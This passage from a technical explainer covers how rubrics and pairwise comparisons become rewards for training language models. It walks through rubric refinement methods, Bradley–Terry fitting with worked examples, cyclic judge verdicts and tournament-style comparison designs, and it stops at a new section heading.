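1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
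2. A judge scores a pool of responses with the current rubric and picks out the top two.
3. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes these two responses, and adds or sharpens criteria to capture it.
4. The judge rescores the pool with the new rubric, and the process repeats.

For one medical prompt about serious symptoms, two strong responses tied under the initial rubric. A new criterion gave credit for saying that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response did. The pool of responses comes from stronger models because the policy rarely produces excellent ones.

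The model trained in the experiments was Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows its win rate on medical prompts against Qwen3-8B (a stronger version of the same model) and its HealthBench score. The last column shows how often the rubric and GPT-4.1 agreed on the better of two strong responses, with ties counted as errors.

| Source of the refinements | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement on strong pairs |
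|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial rubric) | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% |
| One pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% |

Better and more varied responses led to better policies. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the win rate partly reflects its preferences, but scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose. The best policy's rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong responses slightly less often than the second-best policy's rubrics did, so accuracy on these pairs does not explain the whole gain.

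On general prompts, the initial rubrics did worse than training the policy to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro (31.3% against 35.9%), while the fully refined rubrics did better (39.7%). *RubricArmor* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that this rubric-refinement method was the strongest of the earlier ones for training a 3-billion-parameter policy.

### Teaching a model to write rubrics

Zhang and colleagues use a strong commercial model to write every rubric. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model to write them, using existing datasets that mark one response to a prompt as better than another. They showed a language model the prompt, both responses and the label, and asked for criteria that explained the preference. These criteria were either hard rules, which the prompt states explicitly (such as a word limit), or principles, which it leaves unstated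 (such as sound reasoning).

The same language model then judged the pair again using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues kept the rubric only if this verdict matched the label. They used the rubrics they kept to train one 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and another to compare two responses using that rubric. Across benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better response, the two models together averaged 70.1%. The best existing judge of similar size averaged 61.7%, and the same base model without this training averaged 57.7%.

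The filter checks agreement with the label, so it cannot correct a bad label. For medical and science prompts, reward models labeled which response was better, so any bias toward long answers in those models could carry over into the rubrics.

Liu and colleagues trained the writer and the judge separately, so the writer's training didn't take into account whether its rubrics helped. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains them in turn. It first holds the writer fixed and rewards the judge for picking the labelled winner and for addressing every criterion. It then holds the judge fixed and rewards the writer when the judge, using the new rubric, picks the labelled winner.

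Rubric-ARM trains the judge first because the rubric writer's early rubrics vary widely. If the writer learned from an unreliable judge, its reward would not show whether a wrong verdict came from a poor rubric or a poor judge. Rubric-ARM raised the benchmark average from 70.1% to 74.8%, but only to 72.4% when it trained the writer first.

Rubric-ARM, the better judge, also produced the better policy. Xu and colleagues used each system to pick the better of two responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained the model towards the chosen responses. The model's average score on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose from 41.0 to 48.6 with the separately trained pair and to 51.7 with Rubric-ARM.

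### Adding criteria during training

Rubric-ARM finishes training its rubric writer before policy training starts, so the writer never learns from the policy's later mistakes. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and a fixed rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. A reply that adds irrelevant chemistry gets the same full score as a focused one.

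Online Rubrics Elicitation adds criteria to a human-written rubric at every training step. For each prompt, it samples eight responses from the current policy and eight from a control, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. o3-mini compares them in eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric, scores the responses and updates the policy.

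A mathematical bound supports the idea. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in the policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria the rubric lacks, so adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. The bound doesn't cover irrelevant or mistaken criteria, which could make the update worse.

Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the version that uses the previous step's policy as the control. In the middle row, o3-mini received one response at a time instead of a pair.

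| Training rubric | Everyday prompts, rubric score | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing responses barely improved the rubric score over looking at them one at a time, but it led to many more wins on the two public benchmarks. Response length probably explains some of those extra wins. On AlpacaEval, the gain over human rubrics shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length, and the untrained model already scored 28.2% on the length-adjusted measure.

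### Changing the weights, or the whole reward

Some changes to a rubric during training keep the same criteria. If every reply tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen, the Essential criterion gives GRPO no training signal. The same is true of a criterion that every reply fails. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that many important criteria are either met by every reply or failed by every reply.

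The POW3R method gives more training weight to criteria that some of the policy's current responses pass and others fail. For example, if half the replies mention black stools, the criterion for mentioning them gets more weight for now. Evaluation still uses the human weights. POW3R beat ordinary rubric training in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, which tests a competing method, POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.9 points, so its main benefit may be speed.

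New criteria or weights may not be enough if the scoring rule is at fault. For example, if a response contains invented statistics, a new criterion about evidence may hardly lower a graded overall score, whereas a separate penalty would (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *EvoRS*). In EvoRS, a language model inspects recent responses and their rewards every five training steps, diagnoses a problem and proposes several repairs. These can change the criteria, the way the judge scores them or the way the scores combine. EvoRS then applies the old and proposed scoring systems to the same recent responses, and adopts a repair only if it fixes the problem without disturbing rewards that already worked.

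With Qwen3-4B as the policy, EvoRS raised the average of three judges' scores from 54.9 to 57.0 on writing and from 60.9 to 65.7 on role-play. Fixed rubrics for each prompt raised the writing score to 56.5 but lowered the role-play score to 60.0. When Li and colleagues allowed only the criteria to change, the scores were 56.6 and 61.2. Allowing the scoring to change as well therefore added 4.5 points on role-play but only 0.4 on writing.

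### Does the change itself help?

A changing rubric might help only because it ends up better than the one it started from. Li and colleagues tested this by using the final EvoRS reward system to train a new policy from the start. That policy scored 56.3 on writing and 60.6 on role-play, well below the full method.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found the same pattern in medicine. Their method revises criteria and weights between stages of training, and raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 8.8 to 13.0. Retraining from the start with the final rubric gave 9.0, less than the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. A rubric tuned to a trained policy's mistakes may be a poor guide early in training. But each result comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

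*RARE* (2026) isolates the effect of one revision more cleanly. It took a partly trained policy that wrote video scripts and continued training two copies, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric, keeping everything else the same. The copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty, which is a small effect.

These results favour revising the rubric during training, but not necessarily the judge. In *SERPO*, which revises its rubrics during training, switching off the revisions lowered the HealthBench score by about 12–13%. Training the judge alongside the policy lowered it by a similar amount.

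### What a changing rubric costs

The first drawback of Online Rubrics Elicitation is the extra computation. For each prompt, it generates eight extra responses if the control is the starting model, makes eight comparisons, and has the judge check about eight more criteria per response.

If the rubric changes during training, the reward also can't be used to measure progress. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, writes new criteria that some of the current attempts are likely to fail. Its two versions with changing rubrics averaged rewards of 67% and 74%, while runs with fixed rubrics averaged about 95%. But DRACO's attempts scored 91.3% on the fixed rubrics, so the lower reward was mostly due to harder criteria.

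Conversely, the reward can rise because the test has become easier. Developers therefore need a separate evaluation that stays the same throughout training, such as the held-out human rubrics Rezaei and colleagues used. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping broad criteria such as factuality and safety fixed, and changing only the detailed ones for each prompt.

The policy can also influence its own criteria, which is a harder problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) rewards a rubric writer for criteria that split the policy's current responses, with the highest reward for an even split. The responses then continue to receive different scores, but the split does not show which responses are better. If half the responses advise the patient to drink milk, a criterion that rewards this advice splits them at least as evenly as one about black stools. In *EvoRubric*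 (2026), a single model writes both the responses and the new criteria. To limit the risk, the method checks whether each proposed criterion is valid and keeps the original rubric.

Fan and Yoon warn that rubric revisions based on the policy's responses can drift towards what the policy already does. Their method may clarify a criterion's wording but must preserve its meaning. It accepts a revision only if the new wording makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out responses.

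Such checks can catch bad new criteria but cannot add missing ones. Rezaei and colleagues instruct o3-mini to base every new criterion on something in one of the two responses. If none of the policy's replies mentions black stools, comparing them will never produce a criterion about black stools. That criterion has to come from the original rubric, a reference answer or a response by a stronger model.

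## How does the Bradley–Terry model turn comparisons into scores?

Developers can also use comparisons as the reward without first turning them into criteria, but they must convert the verdicts into one number per reply. The Bradley–Terry model treats each comparison as a contest between two replies that depends partly on chance. Developers then look for the reply strengths that best explain the results.

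### Strengths and winning chances

The model gives each response $i$ a *strength* $s_i$. The chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s_i-s_j)\big)} = \sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two responses' scores into a probability of winning. Responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

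The odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $e^{s_i-s_j}$, so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite over C.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula on a different scale, where a difference of 1 between Bradley–Terry scores equals about 174 points.

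To get scores from comparisons, developers run the model backwards. They know the results and look for the strengths. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, the logarithm of the probability of all the results, called the log-likelihood, is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

The fitted strengths maximize the probability of the observed comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites many proofs that this method recovers the true strengths when the data follow the model.

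### Fitting three replies

Suppose a judge compares each pair of three replies to the patient, A, B and C, four times. A beats both B and C 3 to 1, and B beats C 3 to 1. A therefore wins 6 of its 8 comparisons, B wins 4 and C wins 2.

The slope of the log-likelihood shows which way to move each strength:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i} = \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} - \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

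Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the judge compared $i$ with $j$. The first sum is the number of comparisons the reply won, and the second is its expected number of wins under the model. The slope is zero at the best fit, so each reply's expected wins equal its observed wins.

A simple way to get there is to start with every strength at 0 and repeatedly add a quarter of the difference between observed and expected wins:

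1. With equal strengths, the model expects 4 wins for each reply. A has 6, so its strength rises to 0.5. C has 2, so its strength falls to −0.5. B already matches and stays at 0.
2. The model now expects 5.41 wins for A, which is still too few. A's strength rises to 0.65 and C's falls to −0.65.
3. The steps shrink until the strengths settle at about 0.76, 0 and −0.76.

These strengths make the twelve results about four times as probable as equal strengths would. They match each reply's total but not the result of each pairing:

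| Pairing | Wins for the earlier letter | Wins the model expects |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2.72 |
| B against C | 3 | 2.72 |
| A against C | 3 | 3.28 |

The model cannot reproduce all three results, because if A beats B 3 to 1 and B beats C 3 to 1, it requires A to beat C 9 to 1. The fitted scores therefore put A and B, and B and C, slightly closer together than the judge's results imply, and A and C slightly further apart.

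The model's predictions depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 10 to all three changes no prediction. Developers therefore usually make the strengths sum to zero. This works well with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean anyway.

When every pair meets equally often, as in this example, the fit always ranks replies by their total wins, so the model adds only the spacing between their scores. It becomes more useful when replies face different opponents. Suppose reply D meets only A, reply E meets only C, and each wins 2 of 4 comparisons. Both have a win rate of 50%, but D has the same fitted strength as A, 0.76, and E has the same as C, −0.76. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses the model instead of raw win rates because each candidate met only four randomly chosen opponents in most rounds.

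### A reply that never loses

If item A wins every comparison, raising its strength always makes the results more probable, so no finite strength fits best. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that this problem is avoided exactly when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

Small groups of responses often fail this condition. If a judge gives one verdict per pair and never contradicts itself, one response beats all the others, and the plain fit has no finite solution.

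The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which subtracts a penalty for large strengths from the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(s) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

At the new optimum, a reply's observed wins exceed its expected wins by $\lambda s_i$, so every strength stays finite. The penalty also makes the strengths sum to zero. A Bayesian prior that treats extreme strengths as unlikely has the same effect.

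The choice of $\lambda$ matters when data are scarce. Suppose a judge compares two replies once. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value Zhou and colleagues used, the winner's score is 3.9 higher than the loser's, which gives it a 98% chance of winning again. With $\lambda = 1$, the gap is 0.67 and the chance is 66%. A single verdict hardly justifies 98% confidence. A small penalty is harmless if only the ranking matters, but in training it can produce large differences in reward from very little evidence.

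### Two different uses of the model

A learned reward model draws on comparisons from many prompts. The network usually consists of a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. Its training loss puts this number in place of the strength:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

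Here $y_w$ is the response that people or a judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 points lower. In the second case, training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other much more strongly. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default way to train a reward model on pairwise preferences.

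After training, the network scores each response alone. But the loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 5 from every score for another would not change it. A score of 3 for a medical reply and 1 for a poem therefore does not mean that the medical reply is better.

A *per-group fit* estimates strengths without training a network. For each prompt, a judge compares the policy's responses with one another, and the fit gives each response one strength, as in the example with A, B and C. The strengths apply only to that group. At the next training step, the judge compares new responses and a new fit estimates their strengths.

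| | Learned reward model | Per-group fit |
|---|---|---|
| Source of comparisons | Many prompts, usually before policy training | One prompt's responses, during policy training |
| What the fit estimates | The network's parameters | One strength per response |
| Scoring a new response | One pass through the network | New comparisons by the judge |

The learned model takes less compute to use, but it was trained on old comparisons, and the policy can drift towards responses that the model scores wrongly. A per-group fit uses the judge's comparisons of the policy's current responses, but it requires many more judge calls.

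Zhou and colleagues fitted a separate model to each group of answers and used it to select the best one, without training a policy. For each of 192 programming problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 20 solutions and then compared them in pairs, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. A random solution was correct 61% of the time, and the solution with the highest fitted strength was correct 72% of the time. Selection could not have exceeded 83%, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The full method, which also rewrites solutions over several rounds, helped on questions with checkable answers but appeared to hurt on subjective ones. The fitted strengths can only be as accurate as the judge's comparisons, which may be least reliable on subjective questions, where they are most needed.

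*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits Bradley–Terry strengths to groups of a coding agent's attempts during training, giving more weight to verdicts that the judge marked as strong preferences.

### Are comparisons better than ratings?

A reward model can also use *regression*, learning to predict the score, perhaps from 1 to 5, that a person gave a single response. For years it was hard to tell which approach was better, because the public datasets for each contained different prompts and responses.

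In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Annotators rated each of two responses, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, leaving 6,766 for training. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

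| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, using only which response won | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighting each pair by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Ordinary Bradley–Terry training did worst, but it also used the least information, because it treated slight and overwhelming preferences the same. Multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the preference's strength, closed most of the gap. Combining the two methods did best, and extrapolating the resulting change in the network's parameters raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the benchmark's public leaderboard in October 2024.

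The combination may have helped because comparisons can separate responses that a coarse rating scale leaves tied. Differences in ratings correlated strongly with stated preferences (0.90), but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

RewardBench measures how well a network picks the better response, which may not predict how well it trains a policy. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used two existing kinds of reward model in GRPO. One was trained on 80,000 examples with a Bradley–Terry loss. The other, a much smaller regression model, was trained on 19,000 rated answers and compared each response with a reference answer. GPT-4 gave the resulting 3-billion-parameter policies average ratings of 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5, up from 3.59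 before training. The reward models differed in both training data and network, so the similar ratings don't isolate the effect of the loss. People found that the policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model tended to be wordy, which may have inflated its rating.

Reward models have since moved beyond both designs. Many are now generative, meaning a language model writes an assessment before giving its verdict. Comparing every pair with such a model takes a lot of computation, so *IRPM* (2026) trains one on preference pairs but has it score each response separately. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores, and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. The HelpSteer2-Preference results are therefore best read as a comparison of two ways to train a scoring network. In that study, models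 that wrote out a comparison scored at most 90.0, but they were trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the researchers warned that other data could change the result.

### Preferences that go in circles

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single ordering lies behind the comparisons. In particular, it assumes *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as in the more one-sided of those two pairings:

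$$P(A \text{ beats } C) \geq \max\big(P(A \text{ beats } B),\, P(B \text{ beats } C)\big)$$

The earlier example barely satisfies this condition, since all three chances were 75%. It still does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because the formula also requires the odds to multiply.

The condition fails completely when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A still beats B and B still beats C by 3 to 1, but C now beats A by 3 to 1. Each reply wins 4 of its 8 comparisons. Equal strengths also predict 4 wins for each, so the best fit gives all three a strength of 0. The model then predicts 50% for every pairing, although the judge had a clear favourite in each. A judge that chose at random could produce the same strengths, and GRPO would get no training signal from this group.

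A cycle does less damage in a larger group. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but all three beat D, the fit gives A, B and C equal strengths and puts D below them, so the policy still learns to avoid replies like D.

Cycles can arise even when every verdict follows a sensible ordering. Suppose a judge ranks three replies A > B > C when judging mainly on safety, B > C > A when judging mainly on clarity, and C > A > B when judging mainly on kindness. If it uses each ordering a third of the time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. Condorcet described the same paradox for majority voting in the eighteenth century.

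### How often judges give cyclic verdicts

A judge that flipped coins would produce a cycle in 25% of triples on average. Actual judges produce far fewer overall, but they do much worse on some articles. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When judging coherence, the models gave cyclic verdicts on 0.8% to 4.1% of triples. But eight summaries form 56 triples, and between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. In the worst case, Mistral-Small gave cyclic verdicts on 30.4% of an article's triples, which is above the 25% expected from coin flips.

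Cycles are more common when the judge is weaker or the models being compared are closer in ability. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared answers from sets of three models to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo gave cyclic verdicts on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave them on 21% to 23% of instructions in both cases, not far below the rate for coin flips. The case with similar models is closer to GRPO, where every response comes from the same policy.

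*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. These rates are not directly comparable with those for summaries, because the test includes only triples in which the first verdicts form a chain. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when the judge reasoned step by step, its pairwise verdicts became more accurate but contained more cycles.

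Researchers disagree about whether cycles are just noise. Gupta and Kumar conclude that they are, because ranking methods designed to remove cycles did not consistently match human rankings better. The plain win rate and the Bradley–Terry fit matched human rankings equally well for every judge, as expected when the judge compares every pair equally often. Mistral-Small had the most cycles and almost no agreement with human rankings. Removing its cycles did not improve that agreement, so they look more like a result of poor judgment than a cause of it.

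*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The researchers had seven open-weight models repeatedly compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They estimated how large violations of strong stochastic transitivity would be if the models followed one ordering with random noise. The actual violations were larger in nearly all cases, and significant cycles remained when the researchers looked at one prompt wording and one presentation order at a time. The study shows that language models can have structured cycles, but these tasks differ from judging replies, so it doesn't show how often structure explains the cycles of a judge used in training.

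A low rate of cycles is also weak evidence that the scores are right. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure cycles with the coefficient of consistency:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

$T$ is the number of cyclic triples and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible for that many items. In the group where A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, $T$ is 1 and $T_{\max}$ is 2, so $\zeta$ is 0.5.

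A judge that invented a random order for each run and stuck to it would score a perfect 1, but its rankings would change from run to run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measured how well repeated rankings agreed, using decisions about who should receive housing or emergency care first. A Llama model had the fewest cycles, while a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings. Neither measure detects consistent bias, because a judge that always prefers the longer reply would produce no cycles and the same ranking every time.

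### What developers can do about cycles

The simplest remedy is to repeat each comparison. Xu and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. This removes much of the random error and some of the judge's preference for a position, but it cannot remove a cycle that comes from several competing orderings. With the judge that switches between safety, clarity and kindness, a single verdict per pair produces a cycle a third of the time, while the majority of very many verdicts produces one almost every time. The resulting equal strengths may be correct if the three qualities matter equally.

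Changing the judge's instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited success. It proposes removing cyclic preferences from the judge's training data.

Like the soft scores for rubric criteria, soft verdicts use the judge's probability, which developers record as a fraction of a win. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better than B, B a 90% chance against C, and C a 55% chance against A. If developers record only wins and losses, the verdicts form a cycle and all three strengths are 0. Soft verdicts give A 1.35 wins, B 1.00 and C 0.65, and the fitted strengths are 0.49, 0 and −0.49, because the 55% verdict now counts less than the two 90% verdicts. Xu and colleagues found that soft verdicts gave more accurate estimates when they ranked language models. Soft verdicts help only if the judge's probabilities reflect real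 uncertainty, and they still produce equal strengths when all three verdicts in a cycle are equally confident.

Developers can also combine several judges. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is and weights that judge's comparisons accordingly.

Other methods change the model so that it allows cycles. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models gives each response several strengths, one for each ordering $h$:

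$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_h \omega_h\, \sigma\big(s_i^{(h)} - s_j^{(h)}\big)$$

The weight $\omega_h$ is the share of comparisons that follow ordering $h$. With one ordering each for safety, clarity and kindness, this formula can reproduce the cycle that a single set of strengths cannot. Chawla and colleagues added a chance of random answers to this formula and found that it often predicted new comparisons better than a single ordering. Some models needed only one ordering for a task, while others needed the equivalent of almost five. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a part that follows an ordering and a cyclic part.

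These models are hard to fit separately to each group of replies. Chawla and colleagues had 50 items per task and at least eight comparisons of every pair. A group of eight replies with one verdict per pair provides only 28 verdicts, and a mixture of two orderings would need 15 numbers estimated from them. Fang and colleagues add that different mixtures can sometimes predict exactly the same results, so even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right one. The developer would also have to decide how much each ordering should count toward a reply's single reward.

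## Which responses should be compared with which?

A group of 16 responses contains 120 pairs. Many judges favour either the first or the second response they read, so a developer might show each pair in both orders, which takes 240 judgments per prompt. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model, describes training on 128 prompts per step with 16 responses each. NVIDIA used 2,048 judgments per step, rather than the 30,720 needed to judge every pair in both orders.

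Developers reduce the number of judgments by comparing only some of the pairs, or by comparing responses with something outside the group. The table counts each comparison once, in one order.

| Design | Comparisons for 16 responses | Reward for a response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | Share of comparisons won | Doubling the group roughly quadruples the cost |
| Circle | 16 | Average score from two comparisons | Most responses never meet |
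| Seeded knockout | 30 | Final rank | Ignores how far apart the responses are |
| One response as reference | 15 | +1 for beating it, −1 otherwise | Only two levels of reward |
| Fixed set of $m$ references | $16m$ | Share of references beaten | The references can become too easy |
| Whole group at once | 1 long judgment | Score from 0 to 1 | Large groups can confuse the judge |

### Every pair

If the judge compares every pair, a response's reward can simply be its win rate:

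$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} o_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the group, and $o_{ij}$ is 1 if response $i$ beats response $j$, 0 if it loses and 0.5 if they tie. If the judge compares a pair several times, $o_{ij}$ is the share of those comparisons that $i$ wins.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this design to train Qwen3-8B with the model as its only judge. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses and compared each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 judgments. The paper calls this the Copeland method, after a voting rule that ranks candidates by their head-to-head wins. With 16 responses, the same procedure would take 480 judgments.

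The model also learned to judge, earning a reward for each verdict that agreed with the overall ranking. To stop responses from growing, Ou and colleagues counted a comparison only if the two responses were within about 20% of each other in length, and gave shorter winners more credit. The average summary stayed at about 600 tokens with this rule but soon passed 1,000 without it. On AlpacaEval, the model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%.

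Comparing every pair of responses gives the most chances to correct a mistaken verdict from the judge, so the other designs are mainly meant to produce similar rewards with fewer comparisons.

### A circle

NVIDIA arranged the 16 responses in a circle and compared each one with the next, so every response took part in two comparisons. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter model NVIDIA had trained on human preferences, gave each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gave each pair a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

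The ranking score matters only when the helpfulness scores tie. The first response then gains $3.5 - s_r$, where $s_r$ is the ranking score, and the second loses the same amount. Suppose two replies to the patient with the burning stomach both score 4, and the judge slightly prefers the first, with a ranking score of 3. Their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. A response's base reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons.

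The judge never directly compares responses on opposite sides of the circle, so their rewards are comparable only if it uses the 1-to-5 scale consistently across pairs. In this respect, the circle resembles pointwise scoring, except that the judge sees two responses at once. A response might also score lower between two excellent neighbours than between two poor ones.

The judge saw only the final answers, but during training the policy's hidden reasoning grew rapidly. NVIDIA therefore added a length adjustment:

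$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

Each $w$ runs from 1 for the shortest text in the group to 0 for the longest, and $\tilde w$ is $w$ minus the group's mean. The shortest reasoning therefore gains 0.5 points over the longest, and so does the shortest answer over the longest answer. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can each earn a further 0.5, but only if the response's base reward is in the top fifth of its group, which keeps the policy from earning this bonus with short, poor answers. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

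### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament finds a winner among $n$ responses in $n-1$ comparisons, but it ranks the others poorly. If eight responses enter a random draw, the best two meet before the final with probability 3/7. The second-best response is then eliminated early even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this in ArenaRL by seeding the draw:

1. The policy writes one response by always choosing the most probable next word, and samples the others at random.
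2. The judge compares each sampled response with the first one, and the resulting scores determine the seeds.
3. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second meets the second from bottom, and so on. Winners advance.
4. Responses rank by the round they reached, with ties broken by their average scores.

Seeding and knockout each take $n-1$ comparisons. The judge makes every comparison in both orders, so a group of 16 needs 60 judgments instead of 240. The reward depends only on the final rank:

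$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{n-1}$$

The best response has rank 0. Four replies to the patient would always score 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, whether they differed greatly or hardly at all. Every group therefore produces a training signal, even when its ranking is mostly noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested five designs by training an 8-billion-parameter agent to plan travel, with eight responses per group. The win rates below are against plans from strong commercial models.

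| Design | Comparisons for 8 responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Each response against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents have equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did about as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. But the test had only 250 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 3 points, and the ranking of the designs that use fewer comparisons is uncertain.

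The comparisons saved can be used on a larger group. With 16 responses, the seeded knockout needed 30 comparisons, about as many as comparing every pair in a group of eight, and the win rate rose to 41.8%. However, the policy had to write twice as many responses.

Ordinary GRPO with pointwise scores reached 16.4%, no better than the starting model. ArenaRL had an advantage in this comparison, because its judge read the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, while the pointwise judge read only the answer. One of the two judges in the final test had also provided the training rewards, although human evaluators agreed with the automatic verdicts 73.9% of the time.

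On research questions, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and pointwise GRPO won 25.2%. These win rates include only the questions each agent answered, which were 99% for ArenaRL and 17% for GRPO, so GRPO's rate is based on about 17 reports from the 100 test questions. On three writing benchmarks, where unfinished research could not distort the result, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and pointwise GRPO averaged 73.6.

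### One response from the group as the reference

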